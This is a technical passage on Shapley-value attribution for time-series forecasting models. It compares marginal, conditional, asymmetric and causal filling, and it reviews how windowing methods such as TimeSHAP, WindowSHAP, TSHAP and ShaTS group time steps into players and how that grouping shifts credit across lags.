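One argument for conditional filling is that it avoids the hybrid rows that marginal filling creates. Jullum and colleagues argue that a model's output on combinations absent from its training data has little practical relevance. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates when scoring real applicants but behaves differently on hybrid rows, so its marginal credits look fair. Trees and neural networks are vulnerable to this problem, but linear models are not, because a linear model's response to lag 1 is the same whatever lag 2 is.

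Marginal credits also don't reflect context. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) considers a bike-rental model that uses temperature but not season. Two days at 13 degrees get identical explanations, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for autumn. In the two-lag model, a given value of lag 1 gets the same marginal credit after a jump as after a quiet week.

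Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional credits depends on the purpose. They call marginal credits "true to the model" and conditional credits "true to the data", and they ran one experiment in favour of each.

For the model side, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by credit, then set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because setting a feature to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly the size of its marginal credit.

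For the data side, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some of a group of correlated inputs. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, because it also gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. Elastic Net, a model that shares weight among correlated inputs, had a similar effect, spreading the credit even under marginal filling. A forecaster who wants to know which lags are informative could likewise change the model instead of the value function.

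Credit for unused inputs can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that left out body mass index. The index still received conditional credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. Conditional credit could likewise reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through proxies.

An attribution can be "true to the data" and still be wrong about causes. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor tests for diabetes with a blood-glucose reading after the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, but the breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes. With a reading of 130, the paper's formulas put the probability of diabetes at 99% after 20 grams of carbohydrate and about 21% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains more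 of the reading. Carbohydrates therefore get negative credit for diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. An analyst needs to know how a process works before reading conditional credits as facts about it.

### Adding older values first

The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues bring in some of that knowledge through the weights $w(\pi)$ on the orders of joining, which add up to 1:

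$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\bigr].$$

One argument against the symmetry axiom is that, under conditional filling, it splits credit evenly between two inputs when one fully determines the other, even if the analyst knows which is the cause. Adding inputs only in orders that put causes before effects gives the cause all of the shared credit. For a time series, this means adding the oldest inputs first.

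Forecasters often ask whether they need an older lag, and crediting the newest value first answers that. In the two-lag example, this order gives 0.80 to lag 1 and 0 to lag 2. Lag 2 adds nothing once lag 1 is known, so it can be left out of the table. Oldest-first credits instead measure what each new observation adds to the history before it.

In Frye and colleagues' seizure experiment, time-ordered credits fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 of 178 steps. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, so a seizure is either present throughout a one-second recording or absent throughout. The recordings start at arbitrary moments, so no stretch is systematically more informative than another. The early steps get the credit because they come first, and the later steps mostly repeat the same information.

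The credits do have a testable meaning. Frye and colleagues averaged them so that the running total up to step $t$ should equal the accuracy gained from the first $t$ steps, where accuracy is the average probability the model gives the correct class. They then trained a separate classifier on the first $t$ steps for each $t$, and the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total. About a seventh of a second of recording was enough to reach most of the achievable accuracy.

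The comparison with ordinary Shapley values involves two changes, because both the filling method and the order differ. In the two-lag example, switching from marginal to conditional filling moves 0.32 in credit from lag 1 to lag 2, and imposing the time order moves another 0.32. Imposing the time order while keeping marginal filling would change nothing, because each lag in a linear model then adds the same amount in every order.

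In the seizure data, the order probably accounts for most of the contrast, because with arbitrary starting points, conditional credits averaged over all orders should also be spread fairly evenly. A conditional baseline would have shown whether this is right. Frye and colleagues included one in an experiment on census data, where conditional filling alone gave marital status and relationship equal credit, although the model depended more directly on marital status. Placing age, sex, native country and race first in the order then made sex the most important input.

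### Causal Shapley values and later criticism

Heskes and colleagues argue that Frye and colleagues merged two separate decisions: which input orders to allow and how to fill in absent values. Their own method allows every order but fills in absent values differently. Its value function sets the present inputs by intervention and lets the absent ones respond as they would in the real world, so setting a value can change later values but not earlier ones.

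If the older lag influences the newer one and nothing else links them, the two-lag credits become

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 - \frac{r}{2}\,b_1x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2 + \frac{r}{2}\,b_1x_2.$$

For the model that uses only lag 1, these equal the conditional credits of 0.48 for lag 1 and 0.32 for lag 2. Heskes and colleagues call lag 2's share an indirect effect because lag 2 reaches the forecast only through lag 1. The two methods differ for a model that uses only lag 2, again with a coefficient of 0.8. Conditional filling gives 0.32 to lag 1, but causal filling gives it zero because the model ignores lag 1 and lag 1 occurs too late to affect lag 2.

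Causal credits also depend on why the lags are correlated. If a hidden factor such as the weather drives two successive readings of electricity demand, and neither reading affects the other, intervening on lag 2 leaves lag 1 unchanged, so the causal credits for the lag-1 model return to 0.80 for lag 1 and 0 for lag 2. Asymmetric values with conditional filling would still give lag 2 a credit of 0.64, because they use only the correlation. Real series often combine direct effects between lags with shared causes, and the data alone may not show how much each contributes.

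Another objection arises when the inputs are independent. For example, a model might output 1 if two binary readings differ and 0 if they match, with all four combinations equally common. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values credit each reading with ¼. Requiring the older reading to join first gives it 0 and the newer one ½, although neither reading influences the other and the model treats them alike. A model that detects sudden changes would therefore seem to depend only on the newest reading.

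Heskes and colleagues do see some case for a fixed order in time series. They cite psychological work suggesting that people tend to blame the root cause when judging a chain of events over time, which favours putting older values first. They would combine that order with causal filling. The shapr package can compute marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values, the last two with or without a fixed order, so an analyst can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

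Martin and Haufe criticise asymmetric values for treating intermediate variables inconsistently. If $X$ affects the outcome through $M$, $X$ joins the coalition before $M$ and receives credit. If the outcome affects $X$ through $M$, $M$ joins before $X$, and $X$ receives no credit, however strongly it is associated with the outcome. Seizure detection resembles the second case because the seizure causes the recorded signal. A late step with low credit may therefore still be informative on its own. Causal Shapley values also have trouble in this setting, and give carbohydrates negative credit in the breakfast example. Martin and Haufe's alternative avoids that result, but it requires a causal graph and its credits don't add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

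Kumar and colleagues object that asymmetric credits are sensitive to how much the analyst claims to know about causes. Time order establishes which of two values came first, but not whether the earlier one influenced the later one or how to order several variables measured at the same moment.

Fixing the order makes the calculation much smaller. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one variable influences all the others and no other links exist. With such data, ordinary conditional Shapley values are intractable even for some models that depend on a single input. Asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time for any type of model, including decision trees, whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time when the inputs are independent. For tree-shaped causal graphs, they group together all orders that place the same inputs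 before the one being scored, and for general graphs they sample orders at random.

For a single series, strict time order allows only one ordering of the lags, so 24 lags need 25 coalition values instead of nearly 17 million. With five variables per time step and no fixed order within a step, 24 steps need 745 values instead of $2^{120}$. Each conditional value is still hard to estimate.

### Learning replacement values from the series

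*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) estimates such values with a simple model of how the data change over time. The method explains survival models, which predict a patient's chance of remaining free of an event, such as death, up to each future date. It divides the patient's history into time bins and treats each cell, one variable in one bin, as a player.

The temporal version fills in absent cells in order from the oldest bin to the newest. It draws absent values in the first bin from background patients. For each later bin, a linear regression predicts every variable from all the variables in the previous bin, and the method adds normally distributed noise to the prediction.

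Because the missing values are filled in forward order, a value that is present affects only the replacements after it. Anokhina and colleagues call the method conditional, but in the two-lag example it would produce the causal credits for a chain, so lag 1 would get no credit if the model uses only lag 2.

The test compared the temporal and marginal versions on 2,000 simulated patients, with one strongly autocorrelated biomarker among four variables. The target credits came from the same filling procedure, but with draws from the true distributions instead of fitted regressions. For DySurv, the temporal version had a root-mean-square error of 0.0032, against 0.0064 for the marginal version. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the temporal version had the larger error, 0.0273 against 0.0135. Random noise had an error of 0.0265, so the temporal version did no better than noise on this measure.

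Dynamic-DeepHit's error must come from differences between the fitted and true replacement values, because the target credits come from the same trained model. Dynamic-DeepHit may be more sensitive to these differences. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that it may not have learned the linear correlations in the data, but that does not fully explain the error. The target also uses temporal filling, so even the good result for DySurv shows only that the method can estimate its own target, not that this target is preferable to the marginal one.

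On independent data with a linear model, the marginal versions matched the exact credits almost perfectly, while the temporal version had an error of about 0.05, probably because its fitted regressions picked up chance correlations. The temporal version's credits also changed more when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the inputs, both on the simulated data and on records of 312 liver patients.

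For Dynamic-DeepHit on the liver records, marginal filling put nearly all the credit on the last time step, while temporal filling gave more to earlier visits. Anokhina and colleagues think the marginal result may reflect a bias towards recent data. But Dynamic-DeepHit passes the last measurement directly to its output layers, alongside a summary of the history, so heavy credit for the last step may accurately describe the model.

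### Trending series

In a series with a trend, the background data can matter more than the correlation between lags. Suppose a model repeats the last value, which is now 150, and the training mean is 100. Chen and colleagues' linear formula gives lag 1 a credit of 1 × (150 − 100) = 50 and every other lag 0. If the series rises by 1 a day, lag 1's credit will be 51 tomorrow and 60 in ten days, although the model and the daily pattern stay the same. The credit mostly measures how far the series has moved since the training period. With an all-zero background instead of the training data, today's credit would be 150.

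Conditional filling divides the 50 differently but cannot reduce it, because the credits must add up to the forecast minus the baseline. Yesterday's value of 149 predicts today's 150 almost perfectly, so lags 1 and 2 would get about 25 each. If older values were credited first, lag 2 would get all 50. These credits are difficult to estimate when the series has left its training range, because the training data may contain no rows with values near 149.

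The effect is more confusing when a model extrapolates the trend. Suppose it forecasts $2x_1 - x_2$, today's value plus the latest change, which gives 151. The training means are 100 for lag 1 and 99 for lag 2, so lag 1 gets a marginal credit of 2 × (150 − 100) = 100 and lag 2 gets −(149 − 99) = −50. An analyst might conclude that yesterday's value pulled the forecast down sharply, but both credits mainly reflect how far the lags are from their training means.

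A more recent background reduces the problem. For the model that repeats the last value, a background of the latest ten days has a mean of 145.5 and gives lag 1 a credit of 4.5. A background of only yesterday's value gives it a credit of 1. But the baseline then moves with the series, so credits from different dates are no longer directly comparable. Another option is to train the model on daily changes instead of levels. Each input's credit then depends on how unusual that day's change was, and a steady rise of 1 a day earns no credit.

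## How WindowSHAP and related methods group time steps

Long series have too many cells for a Shapley calculation to evaluate every coalition, so most methods for time series assign credit to groups of cells instead. TimeSHAP merges the oldest time steps into one player, and WindowSHAP divides each variable's history into windows. Later methods define groups using knowledge of the system or statistical patterns in the data. Grouping reduces the computation, but the results are often still approximate, and each method relies on an assumption about where in time the important values lie.

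### The number of players

Nayebi and colleagues tested WindowSHAP on hospital records with 62 variables over 120 hours. If each variable at each hour is a player, there are 7,440 players and about $10^{2240}$ coalitions. Grouping the hours into ten-hour windows still leaves 744 players and about $10^{224}$ coalitions. No computer could evaluate all the coalitions in either set, so WindowSHAP uses KernelSHAP to estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

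The complexity formulas for WindowSHAP include every coalition, as if the calculation were exact, and Nayebi and colleagues describe the reduction in computation as exponential. The measured reduction was smaller. Explaining individual cells took 104 seconds and about 90 GB of memory, and merging ten hours at a time into windows cut processor time by 80%. The number of coalitions sampled may explain this reduction. According to the settings reported in *ShaTS*, the SHAP library draws 2,048 coalitions plus two per player by default, which gives 16,928 for the cells and 3,536 for the windows, a reduction of 79%.

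Grouping also gives KernelSHAP more data for each coefficient it fits. It fits one coefficient per player, so the default sample provides about 2.3 coalitions per coefficient for the cells and 4.8 for the windows. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, also point out a numerical obstacle. KernelSHAP's weight for a coalition has the number of coalitions of that size in its denominator. With 7,440 players, the weights of medium-sized coalitions are around $10^{-2240}$, which a direct implementation would round to zero.

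### Merging the distant past

TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues developed for recurrent networks, can give credit to variables, time steps or cells. Write $X$ for the input grid, with one row per variable and one column per time step, and $B$ for a grid that repeats each variable's training average in every column. For a coalition of time steps, the model receives

$$X D_z + B(I - D_z),$$

where $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each step that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Putting the diagonal matrices on the left of $X$ and $B$ switches whole variables on and off instead. Both calculations start from $B$ and end at $X$, so the credits of the variables and the credits of the time steps have the same total.

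A bank customer's history can run to hundreds of events, such as logins and payments, each of which is a time step. TimeSHAP shortens the list of players by pruning:

1. It splits the sequence just before the newest step, which makes two players, an older part and a recent part.
2. It computes the exact credit of the older part from the four possible coalitions.
3. If the absolute value of that credit is below a tolerance $\eta$, it keeps the older part as a single player and stops.
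4. Otherwise, it moves the split back by one step and repeats the calculation.

The credit in step 2 is

$$\phi_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\text{all}) - v(\text{recent})\bigr].$$

Two of these four values are the same for every split, so each new split requires only two model runs. The merged steps stay in the input, and the explanation includes their joint attribution.

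Bento and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 sequences that a fraud model had flagged. They allowed 32,000 coalitions per explanation, enough to compute exact credits for up to about 15 players. They also ran TimeSHAP ten times and divided the standard deviation of the credits by their mean.

| Tolerance $\eta$ | Median number of players | Sequences with exact credits | Relative standard deviation |
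|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025. Even at that tolerance, the random variation was about as large as the average credit, although credits close to zero may inflate this ratio. Some sequences also stayed very long after pruning. The longest had 2,187 events before pruning and 1,130 players afterward.

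Pruning assumes that the distant past matters least. Bento and colleagues argue that recurrent networks seldom retain much from distant events. Nayebi and colleagues object that an anomaly can occur anywhere in a series. But pruning does not necessarily hide an important early step. If the first of 100 steps contributes 0.3 and the other older steps contribute nothing, the older part's credit stays at 0.3 wherever the split falls, so TimeSHAP merges nothing. This leaves a long list of players and noisier estimates.

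Effects that cancel out are a more serious problem. Suppose the first two of ten steps contribute +0.2 and −0.2, the next seven contribute nothing, and the last contributes 0.4. The joint credit of the first nine steps is zero, so TimeSHAP merges them at the first split, and the explanation omits the two early effects.

To assign credit to individual cells, TimeSHAP first finds the time steps and variables whose credits exceed a threshold $\theta$ in absolute value. Each cell where an important step and an important variable cross is its own player. The remaining cells of each important step form one player, and so do the remaining cells of each important variable. The pruned history is one more player, and everything else is another. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of 60 time steps and 10 variables, in which pruning merges the 53 oldest steps, and two steps and three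 variables are important. That gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13 players instead of 600.

This shortcut assumes that important cells lie in rows and columns that are important overall. An event with credits of 0.3 and −0.3 in two of its cells could fall below the threshold because they cancel out, and neither cell would then become a separate player. The package's PyPI page lists the same three levels of explanation and the pruning step.

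### Fixed windows and equal spreading

WindowSHAP does not favour recent steps. Its players are windows of a single variable, so the heart rate and the blood pressure in the same ten hours are two players. The simplest version, Stationary WindowSHAP, has one parameter, the window length $l$:

1. It cuts each variable's $L$ steps into $\lceil L/l \rceil$ windows, the last of which may be shorter.
2. It estimates a credit for every window with KernelSHAP, which replaces absent windows with background data.
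3. It divides each window's credit equally among the window's steps.

For variable $i$ at step $t$ in a window $\omega$ with $|\omega|$ steps, the equal-spreading rule is

$$\phi_{(i,t)} = \frac{\phi_\omega}{|\omega|}.$$

Spreading a window's Shapley value equally across its time steps keeps the total unchanged, so local accuracy still holds, but it cannot show which steps in the window mattered. In Jullum and colleagues' temperature model, equal spreading would give each lag about −5.33, whereas treating the lags as separate players gave −5.98 and −4.67.

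Nayebi and colleagues chose the window length for each dataset by grid search. They used 20 hours for the brain-injury records, 5 hours for general intensive-care records and 14 ten-second steps for bedside monitoring, which left 372, 260 and 208 players respectively. They list as a limitation that every variable has the same window length. A laboratory value measured once a day might suit a longer window than heart rate.

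### Sliding windows

A fixed boundary can cut an important stretch in two. Sliding WindowSHAP moves a window along the series instead, with a length $l$ and a stride $s$, the number of steps it moves each time:

1. It places the window at the start of the series, over the same steps for every variable.
2. It gives each variable two players, one for the steps inside the window and one for all the steps outside it.
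3. It estimates the credits and keeps only those for the inside players.
4. It moves the window by $s$ steps and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end.
5. It divides each window's credit by $l$ and gives each cell the average over the windows that cover it.

For the brain-injury records, Nayebi and colleagues used a window 15 hours long with a stride of 8 hours. Their formula gives 15 window positions, each a separate game with 124 players, so the method still has to sample coalitions.

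The credits may not add up to the prediction minus the baseline, because they come from separate games and leave out the outside players' credits. Suppose a model uses only the middle one of three steps, which raises the output by 4 over the baseline. A two-step window includes the middle step in both of its positions, so it gets a credit of 4 each time. Splitting each credit evenly between the window's two steps and then averaging each step's shares gives every step a credit of 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4.

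Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP* (2025), use the same idea for series with one variable. There are then just two players, the window and the rest of the series, so the credit takes only four values to compute. Write $x$ for the series, $\bar x$ for a background series, and $w$ and $\bar w$ for the steps inside and outside the window. The window's credit is

$$\phi(w) = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x) - f(\bar x_w, x_{\bar w})\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_w, \bar x_{\bar w}) - f(\bar x)\bigr].$$

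The first bracket is the loss from removing the window from the real series, and the second is the gain from adding it to the background series. With 200 steps, a window of 20 and a stride of 5, there are 37 positions, so one background series requires 76 model runs. TSHAP interpolates between neighbouring window credits for the positions that the stride skips. It then spreads and averages the credits as Sliding WindowSHAP does.

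These values, which Le Nguyen and Ifrim call exact, are exact Shapley values for each two-player game, but not for the individual time steps or for a set of windows treated as players in the same game. For one variable, Sliding WindowSHAP sets up the same two-player games, so it differs from TSHAP mainly in implementation and in TSHAP's interpolation.

Averaging over overlapping windows spreads credit to irrelevant steps nearby. A second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), is meant to correct this. It marks every window whose absolute credit exceeds a tenth of the largest absolute credit, joins consecutive marked windows into a region and computes a new two-player credit for the region. It then divides that credit equally among the region's steps and gives zero to all other steps. Both versions assume that important information forms continuous stretches, and the window length has to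 suit the length of those stretches.

TSHAP also recommends choosing background data on which the model's average output is close to a reference value. This value is 0.5 for a classifier that outputs the probability of one of two classes. For a regression model, the analyst chooses it. All-zero series often don't meet this condition. Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained the ROCKET classifier on each of 49 two-class datasets, and for 42 of them it assigned an all-zero series to one class with a probability above 0.95.

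On five real datasets, neither zeros nor average series met the condition, so Le Nguyen and Ifrim used the whole training set as background. Meeting the condition does not make the background neutral, because an average of 0.5 can come from training series that the model classifies confidently, half in each class.

### Splitting windows by their credit

Dynamic WindowSHAP uses long windows where little happens and short ones where the credit is large. Its parameters are a credit threshold $\delta$ and a maximum number of windows $n_w$. For a single variable, it works as follows:

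1. It treats the whole series as one window and computes its credit.
2. It splits every window with a credit above $\delta$ at the midpoint.
3. It recomputes the credits of all the windows.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no window exceeds $\delta$ or the next round of splits would produce more than $n_w$ windows.

The algorithm splits all windows above the threshold $\delta$ in the same round, so the final number of windows can be well below the maximum. With a limit of 14, splitting eight windows that all exceed $\delta$ would produce 16, so the algorithm returns the original eight.

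The stated aim is to avoid long windows with large contributions, but the printed rule splits a window only when its signed credit, rather than the absolute value, exceeds $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, a window with a credit of 0.02 splits, while one with a credit of −0.3 stays whole. Nayebi and colleagues give the same rule in the accepted journal manuscript. For a series with one variable, the first window covers the whole history, so its credit is the prediction minus the baseline. If the prediction is below the baseline, the printed algorithm stops at once and returns that single window.

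Anyone using the released code should check whether it takes the absolute value of each window's credit. If it does, it treats positive and negative credits alike, but it still won't split a window whose opposite effects cancel out. The method assumes that a larger window containing an important stretch will also get a large credit.

Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable $\delta$ also depends on the prediction. If a patient's predicted risk is close to the baseline, the credits add up to a small total, so perhaps no window exceeds 0.01. If the predicted risk is much higher, many windows may exceed it. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that a later version could calculate the threshold from the model's output.

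### Fixing the past one step at a time

Villani and colleagues propose Time Consistent SHAP, which treats the variables as the players and accounts for the time steps through a series of smaller games. The idea comes from research on long-term cooperation, where partners receive their shares in instalments so that nobody gains by leaving early.

Number the steps from 1, the oldest, to $W$, the newest. In sub-game $w$, the model receives the real values of all variables for the first $w$ steps. After that, it receives real values only for the variables in the coalition, and zeros for the others. Let $\phi_w(i)$ be the Shapley value of variable $i$ in this sub-game. The variable's credit for step $w$ is the drop in its value when that step becomes part of the fixed past:

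$$\beta_w(i) = \phi_{w-1}(i) - \phi_w(i).$$

Once the whole history is fixed, no credit is left to divide, so $\phi_W(i) = 0$. A variable's credits over all steps therefore add up to $\phi_0(i)$, the credit it gets when its whole history is treated as one player.

For a single variable, this is equivalent to adding the oldest values first. In the two-lag example from the first section, the total to divide in the first sub-game is 7. Fixing lag 2 leaves 5, so lag 2 gets 2 and lag 1 gets 5. With several variables, the credits at each time step add up to the change in output when that step is added to the earlier ones.

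With $N$ variables, the method has $W \cdot 2^N$ coalitions instead of $2^{WN}$. Five variables and 24 steps give 768 coalitions, which are easy to evaluate exactly. The hospital records with 62 variables would still require about $5 \times 10^{20}$, so this reduction is useful mainly for long series with few variables.

Villani and colleagues suggest that the method may avoid the problems that correlated time steps cause for KernelSHAP, but say this needs further analysis. Filling with zeros gives reason for doubt, because the model receives a real history in which every variable outside the coalition suddenly drops to zero. Villani and colleagues also interpret a variable's value at the oldest step as its overall importance to the prediction. That interpretation fits $\phi_0(i)$, the credit in the first sub-game, not the difference $\beta_1(i)$.

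### Groups chosen in advance

An analyst who knows which inputs belong together can group them accordingly. *ShaTS* offers three kinds of groups. A temporal group holds all variables at one time step, and a feature group holds one variable over the whole input window. A multi-feature group holds several related variables over that window, such as all the columns that encode the state of one valve.

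The main test used a model that detects attacks on a small water-treatment plant. The model's input window has 10 time steps and 69 columns, or 690 cells. The analyst can group these cells by time step (10 groups), by sensor or actuator (44 groups), or by treatment stage (6 groups).

ShaTS uses the marginal value function. It fills all absent groups with values from the same background row, so those values are consistent with one another but may be inconsistent with the values of the groups that are present.

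To estimate a group's credit, ShaTS samples coalitions of each size separately. It takes more samples from the larger sizes and averages the results within each size, then across sizes. In the water-treatment test, the budget of coalitions per group was 20 times the number of groups. For the six process stages, this budget covers every coalition, so the credits are exact for the chosen background. For 44 sensors and actuators, each estimate uses at most 880 of the $2^{43}$ coalitions. Each group has its own sample, so the estimated credits may not add up exactly to the prediction minus the baseline.

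Run time barely depends on the length of the input window if every group spans the whole window. In one experiment with 44 players, 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows, the time per explanation stayed nearly constant as the window grew from 2 to 60 steps. KernelSHAP, which computed a credit for every cell and then summed the credits by sensor, soon took more than a second. That was too slow to keep up with the plant, which records new measurements every second.

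The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grouping, because KernelSHAP also ran partly outside the graphics processor. Running KernelSHAP on the same 44 groups would have been a fairer test. The constant run time also doesn't apply to temporal groups, because their number grows with the input window. If each time step is a group and the number of coalitions sampled for each group is 20 times the number of groups, 10 steps require 2,000 coalitions in total and 60 steps require 72,000.

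Grouping each sensor's readings across the whole window requires no assumption about which time steps matter, but it gives no information about timing. An operator can learn from the sensor groups which sensor raised the alarm and from the temporal groups when the problem occurred, but neither set of groups shows when a particular sensor mattered.

### Groups learned from the data

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) defines each player as a group of related variables over a stretch of time. It uses statistical tests to determine the groups and where each stretch begins and ends.

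The first test measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. For each variable $d$, the method builds a matrix $K_d$ that records how similar each pair of $n$ training observations is. The dependence between variables $d$ and $e$ is

$$\text{HSIC}(d,e) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(H K_d H K_e),$$

where $H$ centres the matrices and $\text{tr}$ adds up the diagonal. The value is high if observations that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other, even when the relationship is not linear. A clustering algorithm then groups the variables and chooses the number of groups. This happens once, on up to 3,000 training observations, and every explanation uses the same groups.

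The second test looks for changes over time, separately for each group and each series to be explained. At every possible split, it compares the values before and after:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = (\text{similarity within the left part}) + (\text{similarity within the right part}) - 2\,(\text{similarity between them}),$$

where each term is an average over pairs of time steps. If the result exceeds a threshold, the method splits the series there and searches both halves again. The threshold comes from shuffling the time steps 50 times to see how large the difference would be by chance. A minimum length and a maximum number of segments prevent very fine splits.

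Finally, the method estimates each player's credit by adding the players in random orders and averaging that player's contributions. It replaces an absent player's values with each variable's mean in a background set. Grouping reduces the 12,000 cells in heart recordings with 12 channels and 1,000 steps to about 32 players on average, and the 220 cells in stock-market data with 11 variables over 20 days to about 12.

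The learned groups sometimes differ from the ones an expert would choose. In the stock-market data, the opening, lowest and closing prices form one group, but the highest price is in a group by itself, although all four normally move together. Kim and Park also tried regrouping the variables within each time segment, for cases where their relationships change, which took about 1.7 times as long.

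The segmentation also assumes that a series behaves consistently for a while and then changes abruptly. Shuffling assumes that the time steps are interchangeable, but neighbouring values usually are not, so a gradual drift can look like an abrupt change.

Neither test uses the model, so GroupSegment-SHAP would define the same players for a given series for any two models with the same training data, even if one used only the last value and the other used the average of the whole history. It may therefore hide a single decisive value inside a long, statistically uniform segment. Dynamic WindowSHAP instead places its boundaries according to the Shapley values computed for the model.

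Searching for boundaries also takes time. On a power-transformer dataset, Kim and Park's method took 0.47 seconds per explanation, about the same as TSHAP and WindowSHAP, while TimeSHAP took 2 seconds. On the much longer heart recordings, their method took 2.4 seconds, while TSHAP and WindowSHAP each took less than 0.3 seconds and TimeSHAP took almost 30.

### Players, filling-in and assumptions compared

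All these methods fill in absent groups without using the values that are present. Grouping keeps the values within each group consistent, but the model's input can still contain an artificial jump where a real window meets a filled-in one.

| Method | Players | Filling-in | Assumption about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | Variables, time steps or selected cells, with the oldest steps merged | Training averages | The distant past matters least |
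| Stationary WindowSHAP | Windows of equal length for each variable | Background data | Steps in a window can share credit equally, and one length suits all variables |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | For each variable, the steps inside and outside a moving window | Background data | Important stretches are continuous and roughly as long as the window |
| Dynamic WindowSHAP | Windows of varying length for each variable | Background data | Important stretches make the larger window around them stand out |
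| Time Consistent SHAP | Variables, in one sub-game for each time step | Zeros | Older values come first |
| TSHAP | One moving window and the rest of the series | Background series with an average output near a reference value | Important stretches are continuous and roughly as long as the window |
| ShaTS | Time steps, variables or related variables, chosen in advance | Background rows | None for groups that span the whole input window, which give no timing |
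| GroupSegment-SHAP | Groups of related variables over segments of time | Averages of a background set | Series change abruptly between stable periods, and relationships between variables stay the same |

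## What the choice of window does to credit across lags

Grouping lags into explanation windows can change the total credit a stretch of history receives, but only when the value function contains effects that involve three or more lags at once. Spreading that total evenly across the lags in a window can also change how much each lag appears to matter. This can mislead for any model, including one that simply adds up its inputs.

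### Terms that belong to sets of lags

The first section split a two-lag value function into a part for each lag and a part for the pair. The same split works for any number of lags:

$$v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{\varnothing \neq A \subseteq S} a_A.$$

Each set of lags $A$ has its own term $a_A$, which counts only when every lag in $A$ is present. *TempShap* gives the formula for obtaining the terms from the coalition values:

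$$a_A = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A|-|B|}\,v(B).$$

For the pair in the two-lag case, it gives 9 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 2.

When lags join in random order, $a_A$ appears once the last lag in $A$ has joined. Each lag in $A$ is equally likely to be last, so each receives $a_A/|A|$. When windows are the players, all the lags in a window join together, and $a_A$ appears once the last window containing a lag from $A$ has joined. If the lags in $A$ fall in $k_A$ windows, each of those windows receives $a_A/k_A$, however many of the lags it contains. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) derives both rules for value functions that measure a model's accuracy, and the algebra is the same for a single prediction.

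Subtracting one rule from the other gives the effect of grouping on a window $W$:

$$\phi_W - \sum_{i \in W}\phi_i = \sum_{A \text{ touching } W} a_A\left(\frac{1}{k_A} - \frac{|A \cap W|}{|A|}\right).$$

The bracket is zero for a single lag and for any set entirely inside $W$. It is also zero for a pair split between two windows, because each window contains one of the two lags and gets half the term. The smallest set that can change a window's total therefore has three lags. If two of them are in $W$ and the third is elsewhere, $W$ gets 1/2 of the term instead of 2/3.

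Suppose an alarm model outputs 1 if lags 1, 2 and 4 are all above a threshold and 0 otherwise. All three are currently above the threshold, and the method fills absent lags with zeros, which are below it. The only nonzero term is then the one for the set of lags 1, 2 and 4, and it equals 1.

| Players | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lag separately | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
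| Windows {1,2,3} and {4} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Windows {1,2} and {3,4} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Windows {1}, {2,3} and {4} | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

With windows {1,2,3} and {4}, the first window receives a credit of 1/2, whereas the credits its lags receive separately add up to 2/3. Spreading the 1/2 equally gives 1/6 to each lag in the window, including lag 3, which the model doesn't use. Lag 4 then appears three times as important as lag 1, although the alarm depends equally on both. An alarm that goes off when any one of lags 1, 2 and 4 is high has different terms but produces the same table.

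The shift can be larger when more lags act together. If the alarm needed ten lags, with nine in one window and the tenth in its own, the nine would share 1/2 instead of 9/10. A network that responds to a sustained pattern followed by one recent spike could therefore appear to depend mostly on the spike.

A test in *TempShap* suggests that grouping can have a large effect in trained networks too. Two of the eight variables in its synthetic data were near-identical copies of the signal behind the target. With cells as players, the two variables received 104% of their joint value, which is the rise in squared error when both are removed. With each variable's whole history as one player, they received 347%. For a linear forecaster, squared error has no interaction terms involving more than two cells, so each variable's cell credits would have added up to its credit as a single player.

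Au and colleagues suggest measuring interactions among three or more inputs by the difference between a group's credit and the sum of its members' credits. A large difference points to such interactions, but a zero difference does not rule them out. An interaction among three lags in three separate windows leaves every window's total unchanged, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

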